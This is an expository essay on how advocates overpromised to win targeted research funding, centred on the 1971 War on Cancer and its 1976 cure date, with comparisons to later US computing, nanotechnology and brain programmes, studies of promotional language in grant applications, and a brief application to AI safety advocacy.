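# Overpromising to win targeted research funding, and what it cost in credibility

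## What a funding promise is, and the four programmes

People who want public money for a large research programme have to say what the research will achieve, and some claim more than anyone yet knows. In a well-known American case, the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, a lobbying group, ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* on 9 December 1969 under the headline "Mr. Nixon: You Can Cure Cancer". It quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, who believed that a cure was close and said the country lacked "only the will" and the sort of money and planning behind the moon landing. The committee proposed a cure by America's 200th birthday in 1976. The advertisement ended with a coupon for readers to post to the White House, asking President Richard Nixon for more cancer research money in his 1971 budget.

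Two years later, *The National Cancer Act of 1971* authorised $1.5 billion for cancer research over three fiscal years and another $90 million for cancer control. Whatever part the advertisement played, the law is a clear example of targeted research funding, which is money set aside for research towards a named goal. The alternative is general support, where an agency funds the best of whatever scientists propose. James Shannon, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wanted something closer to general support. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*, he insisted that any increase should go to basic research and that the NIH, rather than Congress, should distribute it.

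When a funder backs whatever scientists propose, the money pays for a range of work, and few people will ask ten years later whether it delivered any one thing. But a funder who wants a specific goal needs somebody to say that it is within reach, and can hold that person to it afterwards. Three later US programmes, in computing, nanotechnology and brain science, involved the same sort of bargain, and campaigners who ask for money to make advanced AI safe may be entering one now.

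### Goals, forecasts, conditionals and promises

Critics sometimes quote a stated hope as a broken promise. This section distinguishes four kinds of statement because each fails in a different way.

A goal is something the speaker wants and intends to work towards. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) on the BRAIN Initiative, a federal brain-research programme, officials wrote that the programme "ultimately aims" to help researchers find ways to treat, cure and prevent brain disorders. They would go back on that statement only if they stopped trying. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an OTexts online textbook, defines goals as what you would like to happen and forecasts as predictions that are as accurate as the available information allows, and says that businesses frequently confuse the two. In *Strategic Computing* (1983), planners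 at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, forecast that a new generation of computers would show "human-like" abilities to plan and reason. A wrong forecast doesn't break a commitment, although a forecaster who is wrong often enough will lose their audience.

A person who promises to do something seems to create a duty to do it just by speaking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which David Hume thought as mysterious as transubstantiation. A funding promise assures a funder of a result in exchange for support. If the result doesn't follow, the funder can complain of a broken promise as well as bad luck. An applicant or official can also promise only effort. In *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971*, Nixon (1971) pledged to use his new authority over the cancer programme "to the fullest", then called biomedical research "a notoriously uncertain enterprise"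 whose rate of progress nobody could predict with confidence.

Conditionals cause most of the trouble, and are best treated as promises when their only condition is something the funder can supply. Congress wrote into the cancer act that new scientific leads, "if comprehensively and energetically exploited, may significantly advance the time" when better prevention and treatment become available. The "may" allows for the research to disappoint. DARPA's planners also allowed for this when they described military uses that would open up if the technology "evolves as we now expect". Farber's claim that the country lacked only will, money and planning made no such allowance, because it implied that a president who supplied all three would get a cure. DARPA's planners came close to the same kind of promise elsewhere in their plan, where they wrote that the programme, if the government undertook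 it, "will yield a substantial return".

Grammar does not determine which kind a sentence belongs to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, an order or a threat. Gaillard (2024), in *The rise and fall of promises*, described a search tool that finds dated predictions in large collections of text, but a person still has to read each prediction and decide whether it was a promise.

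The headline of the 1969 advertisement was about what Nixon *could* do. The date was part of a question (why not try to conquer cancer by the bicentennial?), and Farber's line was a conditional. Nobody on the committee wrote that cancer would be gone by 1976, and most of the lines were defensible individually. But a reader who took the headline, the date and the coupon together could reasonably have read them as a promise.

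### When a promise becomes an overpromise

An overpromise is a claim about results or dates, made to win support, that goes beyond what the evidence at the time justified. The outcome alone therefore doesn't show whether a claim was an overpromise. Suppose a team tells its funder that a project has a 30 per cent chance of working, and the evidence supports that number. About seven in ten such projects will fail without anyone having overpromised. A team that announces certain success on the same evidence has overpromised, even if its project works.

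This overlaps with hype, a word that people use more loosely. *Hype or not?* (2025), a study of how software might detect promotional wording in biomedical texts, starts by defining hype as hyperbolic or subjective words that authors use to glamorise or exaggerate. By that definition, a plainly worded promise to deliver by a certain date is not hype, even if setting that date was reckless.

In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) defines hype as exaggerating the benefits of a piece of science, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides its risks or invites conclusions the evidence does not support. She adds that going beyond the evidence is not in itself a fault, since every generalisation and prediction does that. How far a speaker may go depends partly on the audience. Reviewers of a grant proposal know the field and can discount some enthusiasm,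 while newspaper readers mostly can't. It also depends on the damage a mistake would do. Her example is hydroxychloroquine, the malaria drug that Donald Trump and other leaders promoted against COVID-19. The two early studies behind it had fewer than forty patients each, and neither was a randomised controlled trial. Patients with lupus then faced shortages of a drug they needed, and some people with COVID-19 refused to enrol in trials of other treatments.

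Fair-minded people may disagree about the verdict in a borderline case, but the cancer advertisement does not look especially borderline. By the committee's own count, drugs could cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer and bring temporary remission in 17 more, which leaves nearly 180 types with neither. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, said in TIME's *The Politics of Cancer* that an effort to cure cancer at that point might be like trying to land on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of motion. These were arguments against Farber's "only", though not against spending more on cancer research. The committee also gave no reason for picking 1976 beyond the birthday.

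### The four-part test

Advocates can overpromise without anyone's reputation suffering for it. To find out whether a promise cost something, four questions need answers, in this order:

1. Who said what, and to whom?
2. Did they say it to win money?
3. Did the claim fail on its own terms?
4. Did belief, money or autonomy fall because of it?

Answering the first question requires the speaker's exact words and what the speaker knew at the time. Around the cancer programme, a lobbying group talked of a cure, Congress used the word "may", and the president called research uncertain. A critic who says that "scientists promised a cure by 1976" merges these three positions and wrongly attributes the result to scientists.

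The second question is usually easier to answer. The committee, for example, printed a coupon asking for money. Nixon's remarks are less clear-cut because he was signing a bill that Congress had already passed.

Judging a promise "on its own terms" means judging it by the words and the date that the speaker first used. Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena, California*, announced a nanotechnology programme and said that some of its research goals would take 20 or more years, so it was too early in 2005 to call those goals broken promises. The terms can also change, because a general promise tends to turn into specific requirements once the money arrives. The scholar Harro van Lente calls this the promise-requirement cycle. A programme can then meet its revised targets and still fall short of what its advocates first promised.

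The fourth question is the hardest. A credibility cost is a loss of belief in a person, field or funder that follows an unmet promise and can be traced to it. Backlash is the more visible reaction: public criticism, an investigation, budget cuts or a loss of autonomy. Loss of belief and backlash can both follow a broken promise without being caused by it. Governments also cut research budgets in recessions, and people can lose trust in science as part of a wider loss of trust. The National Library of Medicine's historians write that Mary Lasker, who founded the Citizens Committee, weakened her own political influence by suggesting that cancer could be "conquered" within years, and that she added to public scepticism about medical research. They may well be right, but showing it would require evidence of her influence and of public trust before and after she made the claim, and a way to rule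 out other causes in the 1970s.

### The four programmes

The War on Cancer is the oldest of four US programmes whose advocates turned a large claim into a budget.

| Programme | Start | Sponsor | First budget | Headline promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War on Cancer | 1971 | Congress and President Nixon, through the National Cancer Institute | $337.5 million (fiscal 1972) | A cure for cancer, with 1976 as the suggested date |
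| Strategic Computing | 1983 | DARPA | $50 million (fiscal 1984) | Computers with human-like planning and reasoning, emerging over the coming decade |
| National Nanotechnology Initiative | 2000 | Clinton administration, through several federal agencies | $464 million (fiscal 2001) | Materials ten times as strong as steel, the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, detection of tumours only a few cells in size |
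| BRAIN Initiative | 2013 | Obama administration, through the NIH, DARPA and the National Science Foundation | About $100 million (fiscal 2014) | New ways to treat, cure and even prevent brain disorders such as Alzheimer's disease |

The budget figures do not all measure the same thing. When Nixon signed the cancer act, he gave the programme's operating level as $337.5 million, but Congress had authorised up to $420 million for that year, including cancer control. DARPA's $50 million was a planning figure for the first instalment of roughly $600 million over five years.

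For nanotechnology, the White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) put the request at $497 million, which Clinton rounded up to $500 million in his speech. The $464 million comes from the National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002), a review of the programme's early years. The review also puts federal nanotechnology spending in the year before the programme began at $270 million, so the increase was a little under $200 million. The BRAIN Initiative's $100 million was a proposal in the president's budget, and the three agencies' shares in the same fact sheet add up to $110 million.

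### Promises and warnings about AI

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade funders, governments and the public that advanced AI carries severe risks and that work on reducing them needs support. Much of that work concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend.

Some people in this field have said that they would solve a large part of alignment by a given date. That is the kind of claim Farber made, and the four questions apply to it with little adjustment. Others warn of catastrophe, which is a different kind of claim. Someone who promises a cure asks for money to make the prediction come true, while someone who warns of a disaster usually wants the listener to act so that it doesn't happen. If the listener acts and no disaster comes, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the warning was false or worked. The cancer committee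 made both kinds of claim in one advertisement. Besides promising a cure, they told Nixon that 34 million Americans then alive would die of cancer unless researchers found new cures.

Promises and warnings may also need different amounts of evidence. Intemann uses "hype" only for exaggerated benefits and "alarmism" for exaggerated risks, and she thinks evidence too weak to support a promise can sometimes justify a warning. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt noticed that the eggs of her laboratory mice were deteriorating. She traced the damage to bisphenol A, which had leached from plastic cages and bottles after someone washed them with the wrong detergent. Manufacturers were using the same chemical in baby bottles. Hunt had limited data, all of it from mice, and industry representatives accused her of alarmism when she spoke out. She thought it better to risk that charge than to risk widespread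 harm to children, and Intemann finds this reasonable when the possible harm is grave. This reasoning supports Hunt's decision to raise the alarm early, but it would not have justified telling parents that the harm to humans was already proven.

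## Why researchers promise more than they can deliver

The committee that told Nixon he could cure cancer wanted money from him, so its members had reason to make the case as strongly as they could. It is less clear why the practice lasts, since a scientist who promises a result and doesn't produce it ought to find the next grant harder to win, and a funder who remembers the disappointment ought to ask for better evidence. Sociologists have described how promises bring in funding and why the consequences of not delivering are often so mild. More recently, other researchers have counted words in grant applications to see whether funders reward strong claims.

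### The promise-requirement cycle

Van Lente's cycle has four steps. Suppose some physicists discover a new superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance.

1. They announce that it could transform the power grid. This is a general promise, with no date or specification, and it interests people who would never read the original paper.
2. An energy ministry and a cable manufacturer turn the promise into requirements. Within three years, the physicists must make a hundred metres of wire that works with a cheap coolant.
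3. Three years later the ministry checks. The physicists have made twenty metres, and it is brittle.
4. The physicists revise the promise. The wire isn't ready for the grid, they say, but it would make excellent magnets for hospital scanners. The ministry decides whether to pay for another round on those terms.

People on the same side can disagree about how specific the requirements should be. At DARPA, Robert Cooper and Robert Kahn disagreed about whether the Strategic Computing plan should name military applications.

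In his 2022 Tecnoscienza essay *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Marc Audétat writes that a promise protects a project for a while by lending it credibility. The project eventually has to produce a concrete result, but that result can be far from the original promise as long as it convinces the funder to pay again. This gives the physicists a reason to promise a lot at the start. The general promise wins them the first grant, and the ministry will then judge them mostly on requirements they helped negotiate.

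If the results never come, the penalty is usually light. The field loses attention and money but seldom disappears. This happened to gene therapy in 2000, when its bold promises met what Audétat calls a cold shower. He thinks people can be held to account for undelivered promises only in rare cases, such as the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos, whose managers were convicted.

Audétat also describes cases that don't fit the cycle. Some researchers deliver what they promised but still lose their funding after a round or two because investors find the result unattractive or it threatens an established business. Others keep winning money although the breakthrough never arrives. He doesn't count how often either happens, so the cycle describes how promises and budgets interact better than it predicts which programmes will lose their money.

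### Competing for attention

Audétat thinks promises survive without results mainly because they are popular. The more people talk about a promise, the harder it is for a funder to ignore. He and the Dutch scholar Arie Rip call the wider system a "regime of promising". It depends on competitive funding, researchers who apply for it, and journalists' appetite for breakthroughs. Under this regime, scientists in a field that looks uncompetitive often have to "promise or perish". Rip thinks the regime will last only as long as the funding, applications and media interest continue, and that it could collapse if people stopped trusting it.

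The amount of material to read and watch has grown enormously since the 1990s, but people's time for it is limited, so cautious claims tend to attract less attention. In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47 per cent of US jobs were at risk of automation. Within months this had become the headline "47% of all jobs will be automated by 2034", and the number spread around the world. When the Pew Research Center published expert predictions in 2014 that new jobs would offset those lost, they had almost no impact in the media, by Audétat's account.

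Better evidence comes from an older study he retells, in which the sociologist Ulrike Felt compared how newspapers in four countries covered high-temperature superconductors between 1987 and 1989. American papers emphasized technological dreams and a race against Japan. Papers in Switzerland, Germany and Austria focused more on technical details and speculated far less about applications, even though researchers at IBM's Zurich laboratory had made an important discovery in the field in 1986. Felt's explanation was that American universities knew they depended on public money and needed broad public support. Physicists in the field were under severe financial pressure and could use press coverage to strengthen their position when competing for funds. Policy makers benefited too, because a success story helped them justify their priorities.

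Scientists had strong reasons to exaggerate even before most people had heard of the web, when they competed for attention only with newspapers and television. In 1980 the *New York Times* urged readers not to expect immediate miracles from interferons, proteins that researchers were then testing against cancer. Researchers complained that such public doubts would undermine their funding, according to *Great Expectations*, Wilson Quarterly's summary of an argument by the science writer Stuart Blackman. Competition for attention may well have made the problem worse since then, though Audétat himself goes little further than that.

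### Do funders reward promotional words?

If these accounts are right, stronger claims should win more grants. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) has the largest collection of evidence, 901,717 abstracts of NIH-funded projects from 1985 to 2020. Two of the researchers read hundreds of uses of each common adjective. An adjective counted as hype if more than 30 per cent of its uses were promotional, meaning that the writer could have deleted it or chosen a neutral word without changing the information. The share of abstracts containing at least one of the 139 hype adjectives, such as "novel", "critical" and "groundbreaking", rose from 72 per cent in 1985 to 97 per cent in 2020. But the archive includes only funded projects, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether unsuccessful applicants wrote in the same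 style.

In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied unsuccessful applications as well as funded ones. Their sample included 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and 3,210 that academics at one US university had sent to the NIH or the National Science Foundation. They calculated the percentage of each proposal's words that were on the list of 139 promotional words, then controlled for the applicant's publications, citations and earlier grants, among other things. The median proposal had about one promotional word per hundred.

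At the Danish foundation, each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with 46 per cent higher odds of funding. The predicted chance of success rose from 11 per cent for the plainest proposals to 21 per cent for the most promotional. By the team's coefficient, an applicant would need about two extra percentage points to achieve that increase, going from almost no promotional words to roughly twice the median. The American results showed an association in the same direction, but with less certainty.

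The raw difference between winners and losers is tiny, although a doubling sounds like a large reward. In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, much of the same team (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 11,000 biomedical proposals to the Danish foundation and the NIH. These probably overlap heavily with the earlier set. Promotional words made up 1.02 per cent of the text in funded Danish proposals and 0.98 per cent in rejected ones. The Danish proposals average about 2,800 words, so a typical winner used about one more promotional word than a typical loser. The applicants' academic record and earlier grants explained far more of the outcome.

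Qiu and colleagues also overstate the growth of promotional language. They cite a rise of over 1,300 per cent, but this is the average growth rate of 130 adjectives, some of which hardly anyone used in 1985. The adjectives' combined frequency roughly doubled, from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million words.

Neither team has shown that the words caused the decisions. Confident applicants might write better proposals and also use more adjectives. To look for a cause, Peng and colleagues replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms, such as "unique" with "specific", and had software rate how positive the text sounded. Replacing all the promotional words lowered the rating for about nine in ten of the American proposals, but no reviewer read the altered versions. When the team put the rating and the percentage of promotional words into the same statistical model, only the percentage predicted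 funding, which suggests that a positive tone is not the explanation. Millar and Budgell introduced their own randomised trial, *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, by noting that evidence of causality was still lacking.

Peng and colleagues lean towards the view that applicants use strong words when they have something new to offer, and that reviewers reward the novelty. They do so because proposals with more promotional words also cited more unusual combinations of earlier work, which is how they measured novelty. But their novelty score did not predict funding at the Danish foundation, though it should have if reviewers were rewarding novelty.

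Hype also differs from overpromising. Words like "robust" and "interdisciplinary" are on the list, but applicants can use them without promising a result. These studies are evidence that applicants who promote their work do somewhat better with funders, but they are only indirect evidence about promises to deliver results by a certain date.

The advantage may also depend on the reader. According to *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation* (2026), promotional wording can backfire in patent applications because examiners have to compare each claim with earlier inventions and may read the wording as overstatement. Grant reviewers have no finished invention to compare the wording with.

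### What funders ask for

Some applicants may use promotional language because funders do. In a second 2022 paper with a similar title, *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell searched 16,495 of the NIH's calls for proposals. The NIH's use of the listed adjectives rose by 41 per cent between 1992 and 2020. For 55 of the words, the trend in the calls tracked the trend in successful applications. The researchers suggest that applicants were partly responding to the NIH. This is plausible, but they compared the two trends within the same years, so officials could have copied applicants, or both could have picked up the words elsewhere.

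Funders in Britain and Australia have asked applicants for impact statements, which promise social or economic benefits from research that hasn't been done yet. In *Impact sensationalism*, Chubb and Watermeyer (2016) reported interviews with academics in both countries, some of whom admitted to inflating these statements. Chubb (2021) later argued in *Epistemic corruption and the research impact agenda* that the system had encouraged intellectual vices in its early years. Academics have little to gain by admitting that they exaggerated, so their testimony deserves some weight. But the samples are small (51 academics in the related study *The politics of research impact*), so the interviews don't show how common the practice is. They also don't show whether the people who inflated their statements won more grants.

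In *Promising Impact* (2026), Stefan Gaillard compared applications to the Dutch national research funder from before and after it made impact plans compulsory. He argues that such requirements reinforce the idea that discovery leads predictably to social benefit, and that they can encourage systematic overpromising. His conference abstract gives no figures, so it is unclear how much applicants' language changed, and it might have changed over those years without the new rule.

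Setting aside money for basic research does not remove the pressure to overpromise. Joeri Tijdink, who studies research culture in Amsterdam, writes that basic researchers have to promise "breakthroughs" to qualify for their own protected funds, just as applied researchers have to promise "impact". In both cases, he says, applicants start from the label and shape their proposals to fit it. Favoring basic research, as Shannon preferred, would have spared the NIH a single public deadline, but applicants would probably still have oversold their work.

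Biomedical researchers spend an estimated 20 to 34 days drafting each grant proposal, and *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* raises the possibility that they reuse phrases from it when they write up their results. Other scientists, and perhaps journalists, would then read claims first written to persuade a funding panel.

Politicians want certainty too. Wilson Quarterly reports that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, then prime minister of Denmark, told a meeting of climate scientists that he needed "fixed targets and certain figures, and not too many considerations on uncertainty and risk".

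### An illustrative example of shared credibility

Researchers might overpromise even if broken promises damage their whole field and they seem to share an interest in restraint. An example with made-up numbers shows why.

Ten research groups in a field each have a 0.2 chance of winning a grant, and a grant is worth 1. If one group overpromises while the others stay honest, its chance rises to 0.3. Each overpromise later does 0.3 worth of damage to the field's credibility. Funders don't remember who said what, so the ten groups share the damage equally and lose 0.03 each.

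| What the groups do | Chance of winning | Credibility loss per group | Net result per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten stay honest | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| One overpromises (result for that group) | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| One overpromises (result for each of the other nine) | about 0.19 | 0.03 | about 0.16 |
| All ten overpromise | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

A group that overpromises alone gets 0.27 instead of 0.20. But when all ten do it, nobody stands out, and each group's chance of funding goes back to 0.2. Each group also bears a tenth of the total damage from the ten overpromises. That share is 0.3, so each group ends up with minus 0.1. With other numbers the result might not be negative, but any damage would still leave the groups worse off than if they had all been honest.

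One group holding out would not help much. Suppose there are always two grants for the ten groups, and reviewers keep favouring overpromisers to the same degree. The last honest group would then have about a 0.13 chance of winning. Overpromising would raise that chance by about 0.07 and lose the group only 0.03 in credibility. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each group does better by overpromising whatever the others do, but the groups do worse if they all overpromise than if none of them do.

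The result depends heavily on groups sharing the damage. If the group that overpromised bore the full 0.3 itself, it would end up with nothing and would have done better by being honest. With these numbers, overpromising alone is worthwhile for a group only if more than three groups share the damage.

Delayed blame can have the same effect even when it falls on one person. A programme director might face all the blame for a failed promise but have only a one in four chance of still being in the job when it fails. The expected loss is then 0.075, less than the 0.1 gained by overpromising. Honesty would serve the director's own interests only if that chance were at least one in three. Promoters with short tenures are therefore a particular risk in programmes that run for ten or twenty years.

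Studies of public trust might help to show whether blame spreads across a field. *A Sociology of Expectations*, a research summary whose main case is clinical biotechnology, states that failed expectations have in some cases severely damaged the credibility of whole professions and institutions, but it doesn't measure the damage. If Audétat is right that usually nothing much happens, the damage in the example is close to zero and researchers benefit from overpromising.

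The incentive can also disappear if reviewers mostly ignore the exaggeration. If a lone overpromiser's chance rose only to 0.22, the group would end up with 0.19 and would have done better to stay honest. Early checking by outsiders also helps, because the damage then falls on the person who made the claim. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a book chapter on the digital economy, describes industry analysts who question technology companies in private briefings and press them to moderate or justify their projections. Analysts cannot verify a claim about the future, but a company that wants a good rating has to face them again.

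The example leaves out that large campaigns try to increase the total amount of money. The cancer committee wasn't competing with other cancer researchers for a fixed budget. If overpromising together raised every group's chance of a grant from 0.2 to more than 0.5, all ten would be better off even after a credibility loss of 0.3. The field would then have no selfish reason to avoid overpromising, and the cost would fall on taxpayers or on scientists elsewhere whose budgets shrank to pay for it.

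### The case for promising

Gaillard, who studies broken promises, also thinks scientists have good reasons to make promises. Promises give people confidence in each other and make cooperation possible. Audétat adds that an emerging field often needs a period of sustained promising before it has momentum of its own. A shared vision of the future helps researchers draw up road maps and coordinate their work.

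Some worthwhile programmes might never get money without a vivid goal. Supporters of a technology that has no product yet can't cite sales or satisfied users, and legislators choosing between a brain programme and a bridge need to know what the brain programme is for. This is a strong argument for naming a goal but a weaker one for overpromising, because "We want to cure cancer and don't know how long it will take" is also a vivid goal. Defenders can reply that the honest version would have lost the vote in 1971, which nobody can test. Felt's comparison is slight evidence against this, since Swiss, German and Austrian physicists worked on superconductors without the American style of publicity, although a proper test would also compare how much money each country's physicists received.

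Another defence is that listeners discount what they hear. Audétat compares promises to fiction, where the audience suspends its disbelief and then decides whether to accept the story. Familiar words also lose their force. By 2020 "novel" appeared in 36 per cent of funded NIH abstracts, and Millar and colleagues suggest that it is becoming hard to distinguish from "new". If every reviewer knows this, the word misleads none of them. But discounting hurts honest applicants, because a reviewer who marks down every claim by the same amount will also mark down the accurate ones.

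Outsiders are worse than reviewers at discounting researchers' promises, as Intemann noted, and a specific date may mislead even a careful listener because it sounds like the result of a calculation. The interferon researchers evidently didn't think the public was already discounting their claims, because they feared a newspaper article that did so. Even sceptical funders may pay if they think their rivals will. According to Audétat, many scientists and officials in Europe were uneasy about American claims for nanotechnology, but EU decision makers felt they had to fund it themselves to stay competitive.

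## The War on Cancer and the promise of a cure by a date

Mary Lasker and her allies lobbied for cancer research for more than twenty years before they named a year for a cure. Lasker, the widow of an advertising executive, had money and political friends. Sidney Farber, a Boston pathologist, had scientific authority because he had induced remissions with drugs in children with acute leukaemia. According to Richard Rettig's *Cancer Crusade* (1977), a history of the cancer act, Farber argued in 1952 that laboratory research was far ahead of its use in patients. He said compounds that might conceivably help patients were not reaching them because there were too few teams and facilities.

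Historians at the National Library of Medicine write that Farber's testimony led Congress to put $3 million into chemotherapy in 1954, and three years later the National Cancer Institute (NCI) was spending almost half its budget on testing chemical compounds. Kenneth Endicott, the first director of the chemotherapy programme, predicted that "the complete cure" was "almost sure to follow". He gave no date, and the institute's budget kept growing for another decade.

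### How the campaign reached Nixon

The institute's funding stopped growing in the late 1960s. Susan McKenzie's *Federal Support of Cancer Research* (1971), a briefing paper for Congress, gives its appropriations as $183.4 million for 1968 and $185.1 million for 1969. A spending limit held the 1970 figure to $181.3 million, and inflation reduced its value further. Lasker's strongest supporters in Congress were also gone, and Nixon had replaced her friend Lyndon Johnson.

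Lasker found a new argument in *Cure for Cancer: A National Goal*, a 1968 book by Solomon Garb, a professor of pharmacology. Garb wanted the country to commit to a cure as it had committed to putting a man into orbit. In 1969 he became co-chairman of the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer. The committee had the same address as Lasker's foundation, though its name suggested a grassroots movement. According to Rettig, Lasker's Washington lobbyist, Luke Quinn, wrote the December advertisement. Besides quoting Farber, the Citizens Committee claimed that top cancer researchers had "not a doubt" that "the final answer to cancer can be found".

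In his State of the Union address on 22 January 1971, Nixon asked for an extra $100 million to look for a cancer cure and called for an effort like the one that "split the atom and took man to the moon". An undated memo in Lasker's papers, *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*, had already made both comparisons. Nixon may also have had an electoral motive. The historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler told KFF Health News, in *The War on Cancer at 50* (2021), that Nixon embraced the issue to take it away from possible rivals. The most obvious rival was Senator Edward Kennedy, the cancer bill's main sponsor in the Senate.

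Lasker then helped put pressure on the Senate. In April 1971 her friend Eppie Lederer, who wrote the Ann Landers advice column, asked readers to write to their senators, and about a quarter of a million people contacted Congress, according to Retro Report's documentary *The War on Cancer*. Lasker recalled that her side also advertised in selected congressional districts, quoting the column.

### Who promised a cure by 1976?

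Popular histories disagree about who promised a cure for cancer by the bicentennial. History News Network's *The "War on Cancer" at 50* (2021) states that Nixon did. In Retro Report's documentary, Otis Brawley, then chief medical officer of the American Cancer Society, says only that "some" people were predicting one. Records from 1969 to 1971 show fairly clearly who those people were.

The full title of the memo in Lasker's papers ends "as a National Goal by 1976". It is probably the memo she sent Robert Finch, Nixon's health secretary, after their lunch in October 1969, since Langley Grace Wallace's student essay on Lasker quotes the same passages from the memo to Finch. If so, it came before the advertisement. The campaigners admitted in its first lines that drugs brought only temporary remissions in the cancers causing the most deaths. In an oral history interview, apparently from early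 1970, Lasker said she should get final answers "in this decade, preferably by 1976".

"Preferably" makes that a hope, and the advertisement had put the date in a question. Congress made the goal much firmer. On 4 March 1970 Representative John Rooney, a close friend of Quinn's, introduced a resolution at Quinn's request that declared the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976". By the end of September, the House and the Senate had both unanimously adopted a slightly amended version. Rooney was one of the most feared budget cutters in Congress, so his sponsorship of a call for whatever funds were necessary carried some weight.

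In March 1970 Senator Ralph Yarborough also used the 1976 date when he proposed a panel of consultants, telling the Senate that it would recommend how to achieve cures for the major forms of cancer by that year. He remembered cancer experts testifying years earlier that a billion dollars a year would bring an understanding of the cause and cure within a decade. The panel's formal brief was more cautious and set the goal of success "at the earliest possible time", according to the Cancer History Project's summary of the panel's report. The panel kept this wording when it reported that December, and mentioned 1976 only as the year by which the National Cancer Institute's funding should reach between $800 million and $1 billion.

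Nixon's statements don't support the claim that he promised a cure by the bicentennial. When he launched what he called the "cancer cure program" on 11 May 1971, he said in *Remarks About a Proposed National Cancer Program* that recent breakthroughs did not mean a cure was "going to come quickly". He did promise that the search would not fail for lack of money. In his written *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, issued the same day, he warned of a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration". At the signing on 23 December, he said that "we would not want to raise false hopes", according to a transcript published by Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer centre.

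Nixon bears some responsibility for the comparison with the atom bomb and the moon landing, which he repeated later in 1971. Both projects had taken less than ten years, and a listener could easily have concluded that a cure for cancer would too. But the date came from Lasker's circle, and Congress endorsed it with no votes against. Rooney's resolution is the clearest overpromise of the campaign, because it treated the conquest of cancer as something legislators could schedule.

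### What scientists said at the time

Scientists objected to many parts of the campaign, but few seem to have attacked the date. Rettig writes that nobody in Congress, the NCI, the American Cancer Society or Yarborough's panel was willing to call the language of Rooney's resolution preposterous, and that the scientific community was silent too. He argues that this was because everyone could benefit from the resolution without having to take responsibility for it.

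The dispute was over who would control the money. Lasker wanted a cancer agency outside the NIH, modelled on NASA. When the panel's members discussed this in September 1970, only five supported it. The chairman, an investment banker named Benno Schmidt, spent the next few weeks persuading the others, and the panel recommended the new agency without consulting the leaders of the NIH. Basic researchers on the panel also disliked its staff's plans for centrally directed research, and in October they got the words "centralized control" deleted from the draft.

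Some of the objections were that scientists did not yet know enough. James Holland, a leukaemia specialist on the panel, told Retro Report that he once advised Lasker that the country needed more basic science. She "almost exploded", he said, and replied that it needed medicine for the people. Sol Spiegelman, whom her memo listed as a suggested commissioner, thought an all-out effort was premature. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering, Schmidt himself said in 1995 that he had known fundamental research would have to come before cures, although he was recalling this more than twenty years later.

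Journalists also had access to the cautious view. Newsweek's *The War Against Cancer* (1971) said, "There is no cure in sight." But television viewers could hear Burchenal, a cancer researcher on the panel, say that the situation had never been "so ready to pop with different leads".

The scientists won part of the argument about control, because Congress kept the institute inside the NIH but let its director send a budget straight to the president. Most histories round the act's three-year total to $1.6 billion. According to Wallace, Lasker said a month after the signing that she didn't know how long it would take to eliminate cancer as a threat to life. If the quotation is accurate, Lasker, the person most responsible for the 1976 date, no longer stood by it once the funding was approved.

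### The backlash of 1975

Critics were attacking the cancer programme before the bicentennial. Early in 1975 Daniel Greenberg, a science journalist, published articles in the *Columbia Journalism Review* and the *Washington Post* that used the institute's own statistics to criticise it. He argued that most of the improvement in survival had come before the mid-1950s, and that reporters had been repeating official optimism without checking it. On 29 May Walter Cronkite told CBS viewers that the American Cancer Society was answering criticism that the federal programme was "wasteful and ineffective". On 4 August an NBC reporter said there was "little tangible to show for the money that has been spent", and that some doctors and scientists thought the war on cancer had been a costly error. Scheffler says that people came to call the war on cancer "a medical Vietnam".

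This was backlash, but not really a test of the bicentennial claim. The extra funding had begun about three and a half years earlier, and a new drug could easily take longer than that to get from the laboratory to patients. Critics complained about waste and about the balance between treatment, prevention and basic research, and they could have done so even if nobody had ever mentioned 1976. The date probably made their complaints more persuasive, since viewers who expected a cure within a year were bound to find ordinary progress disappointing.

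### Mortality statistics as the audit

A promise to conquer cancer doesn't specify how to measure progress. McKenzie had given Congress two measures in February 1971, and one had improved while the other had worsened. The share of patients who lived for five years after treatment had risen from less than one in five in the 1930s to one in three by 1971. Over roughly the same period, the age-adjusted death rate had risen from 112 to 129 per 100,000 people. McKenzie attributed most of that rise to lung cancer in men, which was largely due to smoking.

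Age adjustment matters because an ageing country will have more cancer deaths even if the risk at each age stays the same. Statisticians calculate the death rate within each age group, then average those rates, weighted by the age mix of one fixed population. The choice of population changes the adjusted rate a good deal, so rates from different papers often can't be compared directly. It usually has less effect on the trend.

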